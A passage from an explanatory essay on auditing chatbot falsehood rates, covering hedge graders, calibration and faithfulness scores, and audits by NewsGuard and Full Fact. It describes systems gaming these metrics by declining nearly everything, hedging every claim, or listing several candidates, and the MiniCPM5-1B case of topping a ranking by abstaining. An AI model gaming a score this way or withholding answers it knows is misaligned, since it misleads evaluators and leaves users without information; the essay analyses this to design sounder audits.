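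Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and later asked the same model what number that word meant. GPT-5.5's answers were within 4.5 points of the original number on average. Four smaller models were off by more than 25 points, so they would have done better by answering 50 every time. A strong model is therefore the safer choice for grading hedged statements.

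These tests used words on their own, but a grader sees them attached to claims. Petridis and colleagues describe earlier work by Belem and colleagues in which models assigned a higher probability to a phrase when they judged the accompanying statement to be true. People do this too, but much less. If a grader has the correct date for the library's opening, 1911, it may read "probably 1926" as 0.5 instead of 0.7, which cuts the penalty from 0.49 to 0.25. It may also read "probably 1911" as 0.8, which cuts that penalty from 0.09 to 0.04. This is worse than random error for a falsehood score because both mistakes lower the penalty. An evaluator could guard against them by replacing the date with a placeholder before asking the grader to rate the hedge.

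Newer graders' ratings correlate more closely with human ratings. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, found a correlation of 0.67 between their grader and people on short hedged answers. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports 0.88 with a newer grader. But correlation doesn't detect a constant bias. A grader that rated every hedge exactly 15 points higher than people do would correlate perfectly with them, and its Brier scores would still be wrong. Graders can also be persuaded to change their verdicts. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), models reversed about half of their yes-or-no verdicts on hedging when told that other reviewers disagreed.

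Another option is to give each hedging word a value based on how a particular system uses it. Duan and colleagues did this for GPT-4o, choosing the values that best predicted whether its answers to science questions were right.

| Phrase | Value for people | Value fitted to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| "Almost certain" | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| "Very likely" | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| "Likely" | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| "I think" | 0.63 | 0.71 |

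The zero for "likely" probably comes from a handful of wrong answers. Even so, the fitted values can help a developer predict when GPT-4o is wrong. They are unsuitable for judging whether it misleads people. If 36% of its "very likely" claims are true, scoring them at the fitted value of 36% makes the system look perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.23. If a user takes "very likely" to mean 85%, the same claims score about 0.47.

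### Wording that matches the facts and wording that matches the model

While calibration compares a system's confidence with the facts, faithfulness compares its wording with its own uncertainty. The two can give opposite verdicts.

Liu and colleagues measure faithfulness claim by claim. A grader first rates how decisively the reply states each claim, from 0 to 1. The model then answers the same question 20 more times, and the share of those answers that support the claim serves as its confidence. For a reply with $N$ claims,

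$$F=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big|\text{decisiveness}_n-\text{confidence}_n\big|$$

Suppose a model gives 1926 in 18 of the 20 extra answers, so its confidence is 0.9. A flat "It opened in 1926" is false but gets 0.9 for faithfulness, while "Possibly 1926", read as 0.3, gets only 0.4. The second reply does much better on the Brier score. Faithfulness measures whether a system's wording matches its confidence, so it can't detect a misconception that the system repeats every time.

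To score a whole test, Liu and colleagues average $F$ across ten bands of confidence, so that a model that is usually sure isn't judged mainly on its sure answers. They tested 16 models on ten sets of questions. When the models weren't asked to express uncertainty, their average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, and many hardly hedged at all. Choosing the best of several simple requests for each model and set of questions raised the range to 0.50–0.62.

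Liu and colleagues' own method, MetaFaith, has a language model write instructions that describe the system as good at sensing its own uncertainty and give examples of hedging. It improved faithfulness by up to 61%. On PopQA, the set of obscure factual questions, GPT-4o mini's faithfulness score rose from 0.57 with a simple request to 0.75 with MetaFaith. Human annotators preferred MetaFaith's replies to the simple request's 83% of the time. Much of the gain seems to come from the examples. When Liu and colleagues removed the description of self-awareness but kept the hedging phrases, the four models they checked retained between half and four fifths of the improvement.

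These scores need a baseline, as penalised scores do. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) interprets a score of 0.5 as wording unrelated to confidence, and puts current leading models at 0.5 to 0.7. That interpretation is right for a system that states everything flatly. But a system that gave every claim the same middling hedge, read as 0.5, would score about 0.75 if its confidence covered the whole range, because the hedge would never be off by more than 0.5. GPT-4o mini got the same score with MetaFaith, and the score alone can't show whether it hedged every claim equally. A correlation between wording and confidence could help rule that out, because wording that never varies can't be correlated with confidence. Liu and colleagues calculated this correlation for the simpler prompts, comparing averages across question sets, and it was weak for most models.

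Improving calibration doesn't automatically improve faithfulness. The two were only weakly related in most of the models that Liu and colleagues tested, and two techniques for matching confidence to accuracy made the wording much less faithful.

### Long answers

A biography might contain 40 claims, with doubt about only a few. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LoGU*, made an early attempt to score such replies. They split each one into single claims and sorted these into supported, refuted and uncertain, then reported three figures:

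- factual accuracy, the share of the definite claims that are supported;
- uncertain accuracy, the share of the uncertain claims that the model really couldn't answer when asked directly;
- the number of incorrect claims per reply.

They also trained models to replace uncertain claims with specific admissions, such as not being sure when someone was born. For biographies by Mistral 7B, a small open model, factual accuracy rose from 39% to 65%. Incorrect claims in the average reply fell from 27.9 to 6.5 and correct ones from 17.7 to 12.3, which is a good trade for most readers. About 81% of the model's admissions were justified.

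LoGU treats uncertainty as present or absent and excludes uncertain claims from factual accuracy. "Possibly born in 1974" and "almost certainly born in 1974" would both be excluded if the grader labelled them uncertain. The safeguard is uncertain accuracy, which shows when a model expresses doubt about things it knows.

Later methods give each claim a degree of doubt. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) applies the faithfulness formula to each sentence, and *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* applies a version of it to each step of a model's reasoning. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) trains models to choose hedges from a table of how people interpret them. It checks each assertion against the full text of other replies to the same question.

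All three compare wording with the model's own confidence. To measure truth instead, an evaluator can keep the same steps but replace that confidence with a fact-check result, which gives a Brier score for each claim. Liu and colleagues use the example "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961." The claim that he is an American politician is true and stated without a hedge, so it scores 0. The birth year is also true, but if "possibly" expresses a confidence of 0.38, the claim scores (1 − 0.38)², or about 0.38, as a penalty for needless doubt.

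### Rewarding stated confidence in training

A developer can also use these scores as a training reward. Binary grading gives a wrong answer zero whether or not the model was sure of it. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods, Rewarding Doubt and RLCR, that train a model to state its confidence and reward it for high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones.

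Yu and colleagues trained three open models and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy on four sets of questions. Rewarding Doubt cut the gap from 26 to 12 percentage points for Qwen and from 20 to 13 for Mistral, but raised it from 17 to 20 for Llama. RLCR reduced it for all three, by one to six points. The comparison is rough because the researchers inferred the untrained models' confidence from repeated answers. Training for calibration can also reduce accuracy. With Rewarding Doubt, Mistral's accuracy on one set of search questions fell from 42% to 19%.

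Yu and colleagues also found that a model trained with RLCR could give the same answer several times with quite different confidence figures. Their alternative ignores stated confidence and rewards correct answers for matching the model's other attempts at the question and wrong answers for differing from them, so that repetition becomes a sign of being right. The gap fell to between 11 and 13 points for all three models. But this confidence exists only in the pattern of repeated answers, which still has to be put into words for a user who sees a single reply.

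### Why calibration can't convict a single claim

A calibrated system gets about three in ten of its 70% claims wrong. If "probably" is read as 70%, a false "probably 1926" gets a poor Brier score of 0.49, but it may be one of those expected errors, so the score doesn't show that "probably" was the wrong word. A single error proves the stated confidence wrong only when the system claimed complete certainty.

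Ten claims aren't enough either. A system that is right only half the time has about a 17% chance of getting seven or more of them right. An evaluator would need roughly 320 separate claims that use "probably" to estimate its accuracy to within five percentage points, and a similar number for every other word and language of interest.

A certifying body can run a test that large, but such a test can't settle a complaint about one reply. The adjudicator has to judge whether the evidence available to the system justified saying "probably".

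## How silence and vagueness can lower the rate, and what an audit can require

Once a certifying body publishes falsehood rates, developers have a reason to lower them, and a system's rate can fall without the system learning anything. The table shows four changes to a system's replies that can lower its rate, using the Port Ellery library, which opened in 1911, as an example. Each change works only under a particular counting rule. Developers need not intend any of them, since training that rewards caution could produce all four.

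| Change | Example | Counting rule that rewards it |
|---|---|---|
| Declining nearly everything | "I don't know." | Abstentions stay in the total but never count as errors |
| Hedging every claim | "Possibly 1926." | Hedged claims can't count as false |
| Naming several candidates | "1911, 1926 or 1931." | A reply is right if any candidate matches |
| Retreating to vaguer statements | "In the twentieth century." | Any true reply is a success, however little it says |

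Suppose a system answers all 1,000 questions on a test and gets 400 wrong, a falsehood rate of 40%. A new version answers only 20 of them and gets 10 wrong. Its falsehood rate per question falls to 1%, although half of its answers are now wrong.

Hedging can lower the falsehood rate even more than abstaining can. If a system gets 40 of 100 answers wrong and its developer adds "possibly" to all 100, an evaluator who exempts hedged claims will report that the rate fell from 40% to zero, even though users still can't tell which 40 answers to doubt.

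### A very small model with the lowest hallucination rate

In mid-2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a one-billion-parameter model from the Chinese research group OpenBMB, had the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience. This rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions the model did not answer correctly. Jackson and colleagues' results page listed it as 1% for MiniCPM5-1B and 12% for the next lowest model. Claude Fable 5, which had the highest accuracy at 65%, did not have one of the three lowest rates.

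Artificial Analysis reported a net score of −1 for MiniCPM5-1B in *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026). The model's hallucination rate rounds to 1%, so at most 1.5% of its replies were wrong. Its net score rounds to −1, so wrong answers outnumbered right ones by at least half a percentage point. It therefore got at most about 1% of the questions right, or 60 out of 6,000, and left nearly all the rest unanswered. A program that always replied "I don't know" would have done better on both measures.

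A user on the model's download page asked whether its first place was a mistake. OpenBMB replied that the result was not necessarily wrong, but that a small model can get a low falsehood rate by refusing often. It said people should read the rate alongside the model's answer rate and accuracy. OpenBMB had left the result out of its own description of the model for this reason.

The model was probably right to abstain so often. Artificial Analysis reports that other models of similar size, which attempted far more questions, had net scores between −70 and −89. A model with a net score of −70 answered at most 15% of the questions correctly, so a model this small would do better to abstain on most questions. The ranking was still misleading, because it put a model that answered very few questions ahead of models that could answer many correctly.

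OpenBMB's next model, MiniCPM5-2B, answered more questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports its coverage as 29% and compares it with a larger model, Qwen3.5 9B. The shares of wrong answers below and Qwen's hallucination rate are calculated from the other published figures.

| | MiniCPM5-1B | MiniCPM5-2B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | At most 1% | 8% | 16% |
| Wrong | At most 1.5% | About 20% | About 69% |
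| Net score | −1 | −12 | −53 |
| Hallucination rate | 1% | 22% | About 82% |

The net score ranks the three models in reverse order of how many questions they answered correctly. This is fair if an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good, because all three gave more wrong answers than right ones. Even MiniCPM5-2B was wrong on about seven in ten of the questions it attempted.

Abstaining also helped MiniCPM5-1B on the Intelligence Index, where it scored 17.9 and led all open models of its size. Under the version 4.0 weights, a hallucination rate of 1% contributed about 6.2 points, roughly a third of the model's total.

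### Making a system answer

The simplest remedy for excessive silence is a coverage floor, such as a rule that a system must attempt at least half the questions to receive a certificate. But a floor can create falsehoods. If a system knows only 300 of 1,000 answers, it has to guess on 200 more to reach 50%, and if a fifth of those guesses are right, the other 160 are falsehoods caused by the rule. A floor makes most sense when the auditor has good reason to think a competent system could answer that many questions, for example because the prompt includes a document containing the answers. The auditor should also set a separate floor for each subject, because a system could otherwise meet an overall floor by answering questions on sport and geography while declining every question about medicines.

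An auditor can compare systems at equal coverage without forcing either to guess. Suppose system A attempts 800 questions and gets 160 wrong, while system B attempts 400 and gets 40 wrong. A's error rate per attempt is 20%, and B's is 10%. If each system gives a confidence figure with every answer, the auditor can keep only A's 400 most confident answers. If 20 of those are wrong, A's error rate at B's coverage is 5%, so A is the better choice for someone who wants only 400 answers.

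This needs usable confidence figures, which many chatbots don't give. The auditor can discard A's extra answers but doesn't know what B would have said to the questions it declined. If one model abstains as often as MiniCPM5-1B, too few answers would be left to compare.

Neither method shows whether a system declined questions it could have answered correctly. To find out, an auditor can ask each question ten times, requiring an answer each time, and keep the questions the system always gets right. The auditor then asks those questions again under normal instructions and counts how many the system declines. A system that declines 40% of them is leaving out a lot of useful information, while one that answers all of them but abstains on most of the other questions is appropriately cautious.

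The main drawback is that this method takes eleven runs instead of one. The selected questions also differ from system to system, so the results can't be used to rank the systems against each other. A hard test might supply almost no suitable questions for a very weak model.

A version that takes less work uses questions that nearly any system should be able to answer. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures the share of easy questions that models get right every time. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best model scored 92.4%. An auditor therefore shouldn't expect perfect results even on easy questions, or assume that every abstention on them withholds a correct answer.

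A developer that knew the control questions could also train a system on them, so the auditor should keep at least some private. Artificial Analysis checked for this problem when it relaunched AA-Omniscience. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions were almost perfectly correlated (0.991) and differed by 0.2 points on average. This suggests that publishing some of the questions had distorted scores little by then, but a certificate would give developers a stronger reason to study them.

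### Charging for hedges

Counting hedged errors as false removes the main benefit of hedging every answer, but it also leaves a system no reason to hedge at all. The Brier score could restore that reason by penalising the gap between the confidence a reply expresses and the outcome, though on a hard test it can still reward hedging every answer. The scores below treat "possibly" as 38%, the average human reading given earlier, and a lower score is better.

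| Test | All answers flat | "Possibly" on every answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, 60 of 100 right | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Easy, 95 of 100 right | 0.05 | 0.37 |

Adding the same hedging word to every answer improves the score on the hard test, even though it doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. It makes the score much worse on the easy test, so an auditor who wants to catch blanket hedging should include easy questions and report those scores separately.

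Another option is to charge directly for hedging correct answers. Suppose a hedge saves a system $s$ points when its answer is wrong and costs it $h$ points when its answer is right. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, hedging pays on average when

$$(1-p)s>ph\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p<\frac{s}{s+h}$$

If hedging a right answer loses no points, hedging improves a system's expected score whenever there is any chance of error. If a hedge saves half a point on a wrong answer and loses a tenth of a point on a right one, it improves the expected score only when the system's confidence is below about 83%. The penalty for hedging therefore sets a confidence threshold for hedging, just as the error penalty sets one for answering.

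Some of these penalties will fall on honest hedges. A system that is 70% sure of an answer and says so will be penalized when the answer is right, though it still scores better on average by hedging. To penalize only needless doubt, an auditor could limit the penalty to questions that the system answers correctly in repeated trials. Consistent answers aren't enough, since a system can repeat the same mistake every time.

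If the penalty for hedging is too high, systems will drop hedges that people need. I would keep it well below the extra penalty for an unhedged error, particularly in medicine or law.

### Asking for a best guess

When a reply names several candidates, the auditor can ask the system to choose one. Suppose a system lists three years for each of 100 questions, and 60 of the lists include the right year. When asked for its best guess, it picks the right year only 25 times. A grader who accepted any list containing the right year would have reported 60% accuracy, with 35 of those 60 percentage points coming from the listed alternatives.

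The same follow-up helps in judging abstentions. A system was too cautious if its guesses on questions it first declined are mostly correct, and it was right to decline if they are mostly wrong.

Asking the system to commit to a single answer takes a second exchange and produces answers that it didn't volunteer. The auditor should record these separately and leave them out of the falsehood rate, which would otherwise include errors caused by the auditor's own questions. A list can also be the best reply, as when a doctor mentions both appendicitis and a kidney stone, so an auditor who always demanded a single answer would sometimes be asking for more precision than the evidence supports.

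When a reply is vague, auditors can follow up by asking for the missing detail, such as the exact year. They can also have one grader check whether the original reply is true and another, who doesn't see the reference answer, judge whether it was specific enough to answer the question. Separating these judgements prevents a reply like "in the twentieth century" from getting full credit just because it is true.

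This doubles the grading work, and someone has to settle disagreements, which earlier evidence suggests will be common on borderline replies. The graders also need to know how precise an answer the available evidence allows. If the only surviving record says that the library opened "before 1915", a system that repeats this has given the best possible answer.

### How public audits count non-answers

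Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began publishing results from its chatbot benchmark in 2026. For the first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks and labelled repeated responses to 22 questions by hand. These ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support.

Full Fact scores responses on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Expressing uncertainty falls under transparency, so a response can get credit for hedging and still be marked down for a factual error. Abstentions are harder to score, because the factuality criterion covers both making accurate claims and avoiding hallucination, and "I don't know" does only the second. A chatbot that always declined to answer would also be perfectly consistent. Separate scores show this kind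 of trade-off more clearly than a single total would, provided readers also see how often each chatbot declined.

The benchmark also detected answers with too few qualifications. Several models gave a single broad answer to questions where the rules differ between the UK's four nations, as if one nation's rules applied everywhere. Leaving out a necessary exception can make a general answer false.

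Asking the same 22 questions daily for ten weeks yields about 70 replies per question from each chatbot, which is a good way to find unstable answers. But the 1,540 replies from each chatbot still cover only 22 questions, so they can't be treated as independent. Full Fact found 39 major errors in the first five months of an earlier trial, but calculating an error rate requires dividing that count by the number of replies.

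NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, reports non-answers separately. In its regular audits, it tests each chatbot on ten false claims that are spreading online, using three prompts per claim. One asks about the claim neutrally, one assumes the claim is true, and one tries to make the chatbot produce misinformation. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts label each reply as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. A reply that repeats the false claim with only a caveat urging caution counts as misinformation.

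NewsGuard also publishes a "fail rate" that combines misinformation and non-responses. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) and the NewsGuard (2025) press release show how much including non-responses matters. The debunk figures and the share of false claims among answers are calculated from the other figures.

| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
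| Non-response | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
| False claims among answers | 26% | 35% |
| Fail rate | 49% | 35% |

Over the year, chatbots repeated almost twice as many false claims and also debunked more of them, so either change could have been the headline. If the 2024 chatbots had answered every prompt, with the same error rate as on the prompts they did answer, they would have repeated false claims 26% of the time. On that assumption, a little under half of the increase in repeated false claims came from answering more prompts, and the rest from answering less reliably. NewsGuard attributes the change to web search, which led chatbots to answer more often but also exposed them to unreliable sites.

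However, two audits a year apart are weak evidence of a trend. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reported 20% false claims, 5% non-responses and 75% debunks. The false-claim rate then rose by 15 percentage points in a single month, nearly as much as it had over the whole year. Each audit uses only ten claims, so the choice of claims could explain much of this. In January 2026 the rate was just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026).

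NewsGuard explains that developers increasingly want their products to give accurate information about the news instead of avoiding the subject. Counting silence as a failure is easier to defend in a news audit than in a test of library dates. When a user's question assumes that a false story is true, "I can't comment" leaves the false belief in place. Counting silence as a failure is harder to defend when a user asks for help writing propaganda, because refusing is a good response. Separate results for the three kinds of prompt would let readers make this distinction.

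An earlier NewsGuard audit of Russian disinformation instead counted refusals as "No Misinformation" and labeled false claims with a disclaimer separately. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows* lists the results for 570 prompts: 152 false replies, 29 false replies with a disclaimer, 144 refusals and 245 debunks. You can calculate at least four different falsehood rates from those counts.

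| Rule | Rate |
|---|---|
| Count only false replies without a disclaimer | 27% |
| Count all false replies | 32% |
| Count all false replies, leaving refusals out of the total | 42% |
| Count all false replies and refusals | 57% |

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared chatbots with search engines. It counted a chatbot's reply as a failure if the reply didn't challenge the false narrative in any way. A reply that repeated the narrative with a warning might pass this test and still count as misinformation under NewsGuard's usual labels. Search engines failed if the relevant links on the first page offered only false information. The chatbots failed less often, which is useful to know because many people would otherwise have used a search engine.

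*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) is a test built from about 22,000 questions and answers based on the British government's website. The ODI reports that the project measured factuality, abstention and length separately for 11 models.

### What a certificate should state

A certificate should give enough detail for readers to recalculate the rate under a different scoring rule. It also has to describe the test conditions. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* warns that a chatbot's replies can change with the date, subscription tier, location, language, earlier conversation and system updates.

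Here is what a certificate might contain for an invented system.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Replies of each type | 520 right, 80 right with a hedge, 60 wrong, 40 wrong with a hedge, 250 "I don't know", 30 policy refusals, 20 blank or cut off |
| Denominator | 1,000 questions, each asked once |
| Falsehood rate | 10% of questions, 14% of attempts |
| Hedge rule | Hedged wrong answers count as false |
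| Coverage | 70% overall; declined 9 of 300 control questions it had always answered correctly |
| Threshold | 75%, stated in the prompt; net score of 30 per 100 questions, compared with 0 for always abstaining |
| Grader | Named model and published instructions; agreed with people on 96% of random replies and 85% of borderline ones |
| Conditions | Test dates, system version, language, location, search and safeguard settings |

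If the grader also uses labels such as "partly correct" or "cannot judge", those replies need separate counts. A reader who thinks hedged errors shouldn't count can use this certificate to calculate a rate of 6% of questions. A reader who weights an error nine times as heavily as a correct answer can see that these replies would score −30 per 100 questions, which is worse than answering none of them, and can ask for a new test with a 90% threshold in the prompt.
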